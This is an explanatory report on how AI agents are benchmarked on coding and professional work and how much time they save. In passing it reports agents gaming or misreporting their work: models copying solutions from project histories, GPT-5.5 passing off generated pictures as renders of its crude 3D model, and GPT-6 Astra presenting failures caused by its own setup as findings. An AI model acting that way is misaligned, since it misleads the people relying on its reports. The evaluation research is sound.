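Datacurve, the startup that created DeepSWE, had reached a similar conclusion in May. As VentureBeat reported, it took 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the code solved the problem. The benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve has a commercial interest in finding faults in a competing benchmark. Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, also has an interest, since it provides evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks.

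These error rates would make a strong model look worse. Suppose a model really solves a share c of the tasks, and the tests wrongly reject 24% of its correct solutions and wrongly accept 8.5% of its failures. Its score will be:

score = 0.76 × c + 0.085 × (1 − c)

A model that solves 80% of the tasks would score about 62%. The errors raise a model's score only if the model really solves fewer than about 26% of the tasks. Even a perfect model would score 76%, less than Claude Fable 5's 80.3%. The error rates must therefore have been lower for that model, or some of its answers must have come from solutions it remembered or found. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

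### Scores on fresh tasks and private code

GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE when the benchmark came out in May 2026, so the leading models' ability is largely real and not mostly a product of contamination and lenient tests. DeepSWE's problems are newly written. According to Epoch AI, agents have no internet access, and the graders check what a program does, not how the agent wrote it. Datacurve reports that the graders reject 1.1% of correct solutions and accept 0.3% of wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored zero on DeepSWE, though it had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro. That earlier score may have been inflated, but DeepSWE's tasks also require much more code and may have been too large for Haiku.

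Real-SWE rules out most contamination by using private code that companies have never published. In one task, the agent must fix an online platform's invoices, which are leaving out tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a quote from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code has to report the problem but still issue the invoice.

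Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%. Specific Labs ran each agent eight times on each of the ten tasks, so the top two differ by only four runs out of 80, and solving one task every time adds ten percentage points to an agent's score. The low scores don't show how much contamination inflates the public benchmarks, because a task like the invoice one would be harder than most repairs on SWE-bench Verified even if its solution were online.

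### Grading for mergeable code

FrontierCode is meant to grade code by a maintainer's standards. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) created the first version at Cognition, which sells Devin, and describe it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. They wrote criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. An agent that fails a blocker scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets, with more weight on the important ones.

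FrontierCode's grader runs ordinary tests and checks whether the agent changed more files than necessary. The agent's own tests have to fail on the old code, since a test that passes before the repair doesn't show that the repair works. A language model reviews style and readability. In the later 1.1 edition, a run also scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

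In one task, the agent must add a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer had decided that this mistake should block the code from being merged, so Opus 4.8 failed the task, even though most automated tests would have passed its code.

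Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode results in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Low scores can come from difficult tasks as well as strict grading, whereas METR's maintainers judged code that automated tests had already graded. Cognition also gives agents only one attempt, so a mistake that a reviewer could correct with a single comment counts as a complete failure.

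Models are getting better at meeting these standards. On the current edition, FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored about 17 points higher than Fable 5.1. Poor code quality is therefore probably not a permanent limit on agents, although even the newest model earns only about half the available points.

### How much grading can explain

METR's maintainer study is the best guide to the size of the effect, because it applied both tests and maintainer review to the same code. It suggests that about half of the successes on SWE-bench Verified by agents from 2024 and 2025 would have needed more work before anyone merged them. The tests overstated the models' time horizons by a factor of 2 to 20. That could explain much of the 30- to 40-fold gap Naam estimated between METR-style horizons and the work of AI companies' own staff, although Naam used different models and a higher success rate.

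Grading explains less of the difference between coding and other work. Perfect tests would make SWE-bench Verified's scores more accurate, but they wouldn't make agents better at running a calendar. Agents score low on office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives them 50 professional tax assignments, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts. A pass requires 95% on the grading criteria, so some failures may be nearly complete returns, but lenient grading isn't inflating the score. On CoworkerBench, the remaining grading errors seemed to favor the agents, and the best agent still failed nearly a third of its simulated workdays.

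Automated grading may also contribute to those failures indirectly. Kwa noted that AI companies can train models on anything a program can mark, and METR suggested in August 2025 that models might therefore do better on such tasks than on other work. A company can generate thousands of programming exercises with tests, but testing whether an email to an advertiser was wise is much harder. If METR is right, agents really are better at code than at office work, and fixing the benchmarks would not remove the difference.

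## Evaluations on samples of real work

Most benchmarks test programming, so they can't show whether agents do worse on other paid work than on code. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labor market. They found that agent developers focus on programming, while human labor and economic value are concentrated in other kinds of work. A few groups have therefore collected jobs that people did for pay, given them to agents, and asked whether a client or employer would accept the results.

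### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. The researchers bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

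In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval stone instead of the rectangular one. The client supplies a photograph and a table of specifications, and expects a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

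An agent gets no partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues had tried scoring each project against a rubric of specific requirements, but found that work could meet them all and still fall below professional standards. Work can also look good but miss a requirement so basic that no client would pay for it. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of the paper's lead authors, gives the example of a window design that looks beautiful but has the wrong dimensions.

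In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 automated four. Across all the agents, 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent, with some having more than one fault. Agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and pictures in which a house looked different from one view to the next. A freelancer would notice most of these problems at a glance. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of them to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, particularly when checking means looking, listening or playing a game.

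The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts made with code. The 2.5% may not apply to programmers' own work, because the test leaves out back-end development, the server-side programming that SWE-bench Verified's repairs often resemble. Mazeika and colleagues excluded it because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the web page where they viewed the deliverables. The test therefore includes little of the work that agents do best. It also leaves out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client, which might be harder for agents.

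Pairs of evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they would have agreed about 94% of the time even if each had rejected 97% of the work at random. Agreement on borderline work matters more now that agents produce more of it. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

Scores rose slowly at first, then very fast. The table combines the original results with those from the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's November table for Claude Fable 5.2.

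| Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
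| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Better models account for only part of the rise. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was also giving agents a better harness, with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising it until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The center hasn't published how much each change contributed. The distinction hardly matters to a client, since a freelancer's agent could use the same tools, but crediting the whole rise to the models makes their progress look faster than it was.

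The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to explain that way, because Anthropic lists both in one table, although launch tables can mix results from different runs. The jump is also too large to be luck, since the margin of error on 41.3% with 240 projects is about six points either way. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, however, differ by only one project.

This fast rise weakens the case that the early scores showed a lasting gap. Mazeika and colleagues described the agents of 2025 as "far from capable" of handling remote work alone, which was right at the time. HCAMag gave the best score in mid-2026 as 4.17%, but by early July the Center for AI Safety had published one almost four times as high. That month, in Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark bet that AI systems are gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are extending their advantages over them. Clark has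 an interest in the outcome, but the best score has more than doubled since then.

The best score doubled about every three months between October 2025 and November 2026, but the rest of the gap may not close as quickly. From 41.3%, the score can double only once more, and the projects that Fable 5.2 still fails are probably harder than the ones it passes. A client would still reject its work on nearly six projects in ten.

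### Longer projects were no harder

The Center for AI Safety found that METR's time horizons fitted these projects poorly. Agents did about as well, or slightly better, on projects that had taken the freelancer longer than on shorter ones. The agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game. Yet they could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours.

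This agrees with the nearly flat slopes that Mertens and colleagues found in many occupations. It is weaker evidence because the three newest models in the analysis succeeded on only 15 to 38 projects each and the freelancers reported their own times. But the test covers whole projects with files and software, unlike the short prompts in the earlier study, so the effect of length should have shown up here if length were the main obstacle.

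### An automated client

Paying people to judge every deliverable is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted this automated judge until it matched human evaluators on four earlier models or agents, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. When they then tried it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

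The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer compare two versions of an agent. But it missed so many faults that it would have misled someone deciding whether to use an agent for real work. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic images of it. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it. The center considers such computer use the agents' weakest skill, which would explain why a judge built from an agent missed so much.

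The judge overrated only the newer models, whose work looked better. A test relying on this judge would have shown faster progress than human evaluators found. SWE-bench Verified's graders have a related weakness, since they pass code that maintainers would reject, but they do run the code.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job with the best agents then available, and they failed every task. In a larger test that October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had about the same context as a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

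Epoch graded the results against rubrics based on what it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They regard this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it, and a task is fit to automate only when a model meets every rubric item.

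The 65% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the items vary in difficulty and importance. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though its own setup had caused them.

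To fix that report, a colleague would have to notice the fault, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, not just correct a third of it. A reader who missed the fault would come away with a false belief about the models, even if the rest of the report was good.

The p^n formula applies to requirements as well as to steps. If an employer insists on all ten of a job's requirements, an agent with an independent 65% chance of meeting each one will satisfy the employer only 1.3% of the time. To produce acceptable work half the time, it needs a 93% chance of meeting each requirement.

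The same calculation may help explain the sudden rise on the Remote Labor Index. If each project had ten independent and equally hard requirements, an agent whose acceptance rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% would have gone from meeting 69% of them to 92%. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard, so these figures are only an illustration. But Mazeika and colleagues found steady improvement in 2025 when they compared agents' work directly with that of other agents, even though clients would have accepted almost none of it. A rubric score can show progress before the work is of much use to anyone, and a small further gain can then make many projects acceptable at once.

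Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped chart-making from its test and now partly automates it in daily work. The same model did worse at designing a good graphic. Given many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed so much information into a graph that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

Removing tasks that agents can do also lowers the average score. If the chart task had stayed in with full marks and all 12 tasks had counted equally, the leaders would have scored about 68%. The difference is small so far, but it will grow if Epoch keeps removing solved tasks. The score could then stay flat even as agents take over more tasks from staff.

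Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general capability, up from 166 for Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had also almost doubled the best score on the Remote Labor Index. Still, Epoch is a single organization that wrote both the tasks and the standards, and research design is probably harder to delegate than most office work.

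### Long projects with a checkable answer

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to test professional work on a larger scale without human judges. They worked with more than 250 experts, many of whom submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields in 13 industry groups, which the researchers derived from US government lists of occupations after excluding mainly physical work. Of these tasks, 323 were not ready to use because they were still waiting for quality control.

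The agent works on a remote computer with the software a professional would use. It gets the input files and a description of the task, but can't see the expert's reference answer. When it finishes, a program compares its output with the reference or checks it against a rubric, and scores it from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues' main results count only full passes.

They admit a task only if a program can check the result. For example, they would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", because it has no definite answer. They would accept rebuilding an existing game in a particular program, because a grader can make the same moves in both versions and compare the maps, character attributes and events. This makes grading consistent, but it leaves out much of the open-ended work on which Epoch found agents weakest.

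Agents still did badly. The paper's strongest combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed fewer than half of the tasks in the benchmark's easiest tier and fewer than 10% in the hardest, although it had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. Mainstream agents averaged below 1% in the hardest tier. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) puts GPT-5.5's overall pass rate in June at 26.2%. Later models probably do much better, since Fable 5.2 has automated more than six times as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as GPT-5.5 did.

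Sun and colleagues think the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects is "largely an evaluation problem". They argue that developers improve what they can measure, and that nobody had measured long professional projects well. Their own results only partly support this. GPT-5.5's scores show that an easier test was misleading, but agents that fail most of the tasks also lack the ability to do them, which a better test doesn't change.

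The researchers hope developers will improve agents on this kind of work, as they did on earlier benchmarks, but that could also make the scores less informative. Sun and colleagues have released only 150 of the tasks, so models can't memorize the rest. But Kwa's warning about gradable benchmarks still applies, because a company could train its models on similar projects.

### Why models do better on GDPval

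*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and the Remote Labor Index reported very different results in the same month. For *GDPval*, OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to supply tasks representative of their work in 44 occupations. The best models approached the experts in the quality of their work. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best agent failed 39 times out of 40.

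Each task calls for a deliverable such as a document or spreadsheet. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* gives some examples. An account manager at a medical equipment company must write a price quote, using a spreadsheet of prices and international standards available online. A supervisor at an investigation firm must turn two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim. A government employee must answer an email about a retirement savings plan. Experts then compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, as *ShellBench* (2026) notes, and choose the one they prefer.

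Grading explains little of the difference between the two tests, because evaluators on the Remote Labor Index also compare the agent's work with a professional's and accept it if it is as good. They know which work is the professional's, and this could make them harsher on the agent, but a corrupted file or an eight-second video would fail a blind comparison too. Project length is not a convincing explanation either. The freelance projects took people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier benchmarks, but longer projects within the Remote Labor Index were no harder.

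The kind of work probably matters most. A language model can produce a quote, a report or an email mostly by reading and writing, but to make an animation or a building design, it has to operate specialized software and judge how the result looks or sounds. Agents' few successes on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 included report writing and web data collection, which resemble GDPval's tasks.

GDPval's tasks also come with clear instructions. According to Surge AI, expert graders considered 89% of the 220 published tasks well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they got more context. When the task is to prepare a quote, someone else has already decided that the customer needs one and found the right price list. Agents may therefore match an expert at preparing the quote and still be poor at the account manager's job, which includes finding out what the customer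 wants.

### Context, credit and choice of tasks

The four tests differ in several ways at once, so a gap between two scores rarely has a single cause.

| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Who grades | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | The client's brief and files | A client would accept the work | Three people | Past freelance projects, without teamwork or client contact |
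| Epoch Automation Reports | About what a new hire would have | Meeting every rubric item, though the score gives partial credit | Epoch, by its standards for staff | Epoch's regular work, minus a task that a model now does |
| Agents' Last Exam | A description, files and software | A full pass | A program | Experts' long projects with checkable results |
| GDPval | A request, often with files | An expert prefers it to a professional's work | Experts who don't know which is which | Typical deliverables in 44 occupations |

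CoworkerBench's designers chose tasks because a particular model had failed them. None of these groups describes doing that, but Epoch's removal of its chart task has a similar effect, and Sun and colleagues looked for projects at the edge of what agents can do. Their low scores are therefore poor estimates of how often an agent would fail at an average day's work. The Remote Labor Index is closer to an ordinary sample in one respect, because its projects took freelancers about as long as a random selection of Upwork jobs.

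Upwork has combined a rubric with a test of acceptance. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes Upwork's set of 322 jobs, all of which human freelancers had completed to a client's satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical. An agent that misses a critical criterion fails the job, so a neat layout can't make up for a wrong dimension. The developer can still see which other criteria the agent met.

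The scoring method can even change which model looks best. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%. On the same test, Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead, by 1800 to 1785, in a rating that compares models with one another. Yet on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work almost twice as often. That index covers a different type of work, much of it freelance design of 3D objects, hardware and animations, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for such design. Someone who needs a product video might choose Fable 5.2 because of that score, but the score is little help in choosing an agent to write insurance reports.

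## Why a partly reliable agent may save little time

Claude Fable 5.2 does acceptable work on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the median project takes a person 11.5 hours. For someone who would otherwise do such projects by hand, the agent saves an average of about 4 hours 45 minutes of project work. But that person also has to write the brief and check the result, which takes time that benchmarks don't measure. If this takes longer than 4 hours 45 minutes per project, the agent saves no time overall.

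### The expected saving

Suppose a person gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and either accepts it or does the whole task again from scratch. The average time saved is:

saving = p × h − s − v − u × L

- p is the share of outputs the person accepts.
- h is the time the task takes by hand.
- s is the time needed to instruct the agent.
- v is the time needed to check its output.
- u is the chance that a serious error slips through the check.
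- L is the time it later costs to deal with such an error.

Delegating always takes s + v, plus h if the person rejects the output. The table compares a 60-minute task, which takes 5 minutes to explain and 10 to check, with a 5-minute email, which takes 1 minute to explain and 2 to check. It does not yet account for unnoticed errors.

| Share of outputs accepted | Saving on the 60-minute task | Saving on the 5-minute email |
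|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 min | −1.75 min |
| 50% | 15 min | −0.5 min |
| 60% | 21 min | 0 min |
| 95% | 42 min | 1.75 min |
| 100% | 45 min | 2 min |

Using the agent breaks even at a success rate of 25% on the longer task and 60% on the email. At 95%, it saves 42 minutes on the longer task and less than 2 on the email.

Patwardhan and colleagues used nearly the same formula to estimate how much time models would save the experts in GDPval. The experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, but graders rated its output better than a professional's only 39% of the time. Including the time to review the output and redo the task when it fell short, GPT-5 would save an expert an average of 44 minutes per task, making the expert 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, whose output was rated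 better 12.5% of the time, an expert would lose an hour per task.

It is pessimistic to assume that people redo every rejected output from scratch, since they often repair a flawed draft. METR estimated that making code mergeable after it had passed its tests took about a third of the original working time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recalculated the GDPval figure assuming instead that repairs take no time, and got a speed-up of 3.56 times. The true figure for GPT-5 probably lies between the original figure and this one. Even a perfect, instant model could not make this work more than 3.7 times as fast, because review alone takes 27% of the time needed to do the task by hand.

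### Errors that nobody notices

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which the formula's last term covers. Suppose there is a 1% chance of missing an error that takes three hours to fix. That adds an average of 1.8 minutes per task, which reduces the saving on the 60-minute task from 42 minutes to about 40 and eliminates the saving on the email.

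People make mistakes too, so only the errors beyond those they would have made by hand count against delegating. Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved by this extra error rate to find how much time an error can lose before delegating stops being worthwhile. With an extra error rate of 1%, the 60-minute task is worth delegating unless an error loses more than 70 hours. The limit for the email is just under three hours.

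The person who saves the time often doesn't bear the loss from an error. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a financial brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive until somebody relies on the figures. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a rational worker may skip the checks if the employer bears most of the loss. In its model, a small difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check everything and the other to check nothing.

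More checking raises v but lowers u, so the user has to balance the two. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error rises with checking time, with diminishing returns. Suppose an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but 10 hours to deal with if the user misses it. If the agent makes errors in 10% of its outputs, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. If it makes errors in 1%, the best time is under a minute. In both cases about 0.85% of the outputs still contain an error after checking, because the user checks a better agent less. Checking is worthwhile unless the agent's error rate is below 0.85%.

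A better agent may therefore save time for years before it makes the finished work more accurate. The exact figures depend on simple assumptions, including that the user knows the agent's error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the user is wrong about that rate by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When told the true rate, the model let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the prompt, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. People might behave differently from this one model, which was following explicit instructions about those times.

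### Why short tasks have less to gain

METR's account predicts that agents will be most useful on short tasks, because they are most reliable there. But under the formula, the time saved also depends on the length of the task. An agent that wrote every email perfectly would save two minutes per email, or 40% of the time it takes by hand. One that failed half of its 60-minute tasks would save an average of 15 minutes per task, or 25%. At equal reliability, an agent would save more on the longer task, both in minutes and as a share of the time by hand.

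Combining the formula with METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows which tasks would have been quicker to delegate. This assumes that any task takes 5 minutes to explain and that checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, close to the proportion in GDPval. Delegation would have saved the most time, about 10 minutes, on tasks of around an hour. Explaining a task and checking the result would have taken longer than doing it by hand if the task was shorter than about 8 minutes. On tasks over two and a half hours, the agent would have failed too often to make up for the time spent checking.

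Longer time horizons greatly raise the upper limit on the length of tasks worth delegating but hardly change the lower limit. Even a perfect agent saves no time on a task that is quicker to do than to explain, and with the same overheads, using one would lose time on any task shorter than about 7 minutes. That may be part of why agents that can finish a week of programming still don't take over much of an executive assistant's day.

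### Work that is hard to hand over in pieces

For some tasks, explaining the task to an AI model is most of the work. Epoch AI illustrated this in 2025 with emails that one of its researchers had received. To have a model answer one about a possible job, the researcher would have had to tell it whether he was interested and when he was free. For another, he would have had to tell it what two people had said in an earlier conversation. By the time he had typed out those facts, he would have nearly written the reply himself.

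Access to a calendar solves part of this problem. Recording every conversation in an office would solve more of it, but Epoch AI notes that this would create privacy and security problems and require people to accept being recorded. It also argues that dividing a whole job into very short tasks would not make it possible to automate. Each task depends on context from the others, and when the result is wrong, it is hard to tell which task caused the failure. Failures also compound, so by the p^n formula, five linked steps that are each 90% reliable all succeed only 59% of the time.

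The economist Luis Garicano makes a related argument about employment in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Employers pay for bundles of tasks, and the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to separate one task from the rest. He gives three reasons why this can be expensive:

- Nobody can tell in advance which cases will be difficult. A routine call to customer service may reveal a much harder problem, and a manager at a Chinese customer service firm told one of Garicano's co-authors that switching constantly between AI and staff would cost too much.
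- Doing one task can make a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who has seen only the image.
- When AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is hard to say who caused a mistake, and clients and regulators want someone to be accountable.

Garicano, Li and Wu turn this into a formal model in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. Garicano illustrates the difference by comparing bookkeeping clerks with accountants and auditors. The US government expects the number of clerks to fall by 6% over a decade and the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5%. Both groups work with ledgers, but an accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client and signs the audit. These forecasts could be wrong for reasons unrelated to bundling.

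### When the weakest step limits the result

Some economic models describe work in which every part has to go well. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI by multiplying together the quality of a job's tasks. If ten tasks are done perfectly and the quality of one then falls by half, the value of the whole job also falls by half, even though the average quality is still 95%. An agent that is excellent at nine of the tasks can therefore add little if it does the tenth badly and nobody steps in.

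In the same model, an agent can also help by freeing the worker to spend more time on other tasks, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Suppose a job has five equal tasks and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. After handing over one, the worker has 25% more time for each of the remaining four, and multiplying those gains together makes output 2.4 times as high. Output would still rise even if the agent did its task at 41% of the worker's former quality. That result depends heavily on quality rising in proportion to time, and few people would write an email 25% better by spending 25% longer on it.

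Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a similar idea to the quantity of work in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if the output of every other task is unlimited. If an engineer spends a third of the week writing code, an agent that did all of it instantly would save at most a third of the week. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert".

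All these models assume that tasks depend on one another. They explain how large gains on some tasks could have small effects on a whole job, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Ways to save more time

Faster checking lowers both v and u. In Lijo's example of an agent that makes errors in 10% of outputs, suppose a tool cuts the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1. The best checking time falls from 12 minutes to 4, and the share of outputs that go out with an error falls from 0.85% to 0.17%. A more accurate agent would also reduce checking time, but not the share of outputs that go out with an error. The tool helps only if it checks what the user cares about. A program can confirm that an invoice adds up, but it can't easily confirm that the client agreed to the price. Barres and colleagues found with their simulated workdays that a second AI model is a less dependable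 checker.

How much time retrying saves also depends on how long each check takes. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that if an expert in GDPval kept asking GPT-5 for new versions until one was good enough, the average task would take 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working by hand. With GPT-4o it would take almost 15 hours, more than twice as long as working by hand, because each of about eight attempts needs a 109-minute review. If a program could do the review in seconds, retrying would save time even at GPT-4o's success rate. But the calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, and agents fail some tasks every time. Retrying also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

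People could check less of an agent's work if it flagged the doubtful parts. Suppose the email agent is right 95% of the time and flags 10% of its drafts, including all the bad ones. The user would then read only the flagged drafts, and the average saving would roughly double, from 1.75 minutes to 3.55. Rabanser and colleagues want agents to report their confidence for this purpose, but current agents' confidence often doesn't distinguish their failures from their successes.

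Users can also test an agent themselves to decide when to stop checking its work. Lijo calculates that a user would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% sure that the agent's error rate is below 0.85%. Someone who delegates 30 similar emails a day could do that in 12 working days, but someone who delegates one report a week would need almost seven years. Unchecked delegation is therefore easier to justify for frequent, repetitive work, as long as neither the work nor the agent changes.

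The last option is to reorganize the work around the agent. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a person who lets an agent do several steps in a row and checks only the final result. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, whether it covers one step or five, and the agent redoes the checked work after each failure. If there are five steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, checking every step takes an average of 56 minutes, while checking once at the end takes 17. At 50% reliability, checking every step takes 100 minutes and checking once takes more than five hours. Checking once is faster above about 67% reliability, so a modest improvement that takes an agent past that point can make it worth switching to a single check.

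Delegating to an agent works best when the steps that suit AI come one after another. Demirer and colleagues contrast preparing a lecture, where an agent can handle research, examples and slides together, with tutoring, where such steps alternate with a student's questions. They found that AI does a smaller share of the work in occupations where these steps are scattered than in occupations with as many suitable steps close together. A GPT model supplied the order of the steps, so the finding depends on how accurate that order was for each job.

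Programming benefits from all of these. Tests check much of the work in seconds, so an agent can quickly try again. The agent works on a separate copy of the code, so its mistakes are easy to undo until someone releases its changes. The project's files contain much of the context that a person would otherwise have to explain, and an agent can write, run and repair code in one unbroken sequence. Hong and colleagues also found that agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks.

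Tests miss many of the faults that make maintainers reject a change, so someone still has to read the code. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. If an agent takes over all the writing, but the programmer needs twice as long to debug code that someone else wrote, the agent saves no time.

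## Trials, usage records and surveys from workplaces

Researchers can directly measure whether AI saves programmers time by running a randomized trial, in which chance decides which tasks programmers may use AI for. If programmers chose for themselves, they would tend to give AI the tasks that suit it, so the comparison would partly be between easy work and hard work. Randomization leaves only chance differences between the two groups of tasks.

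### Developers who were slower with AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran such a trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

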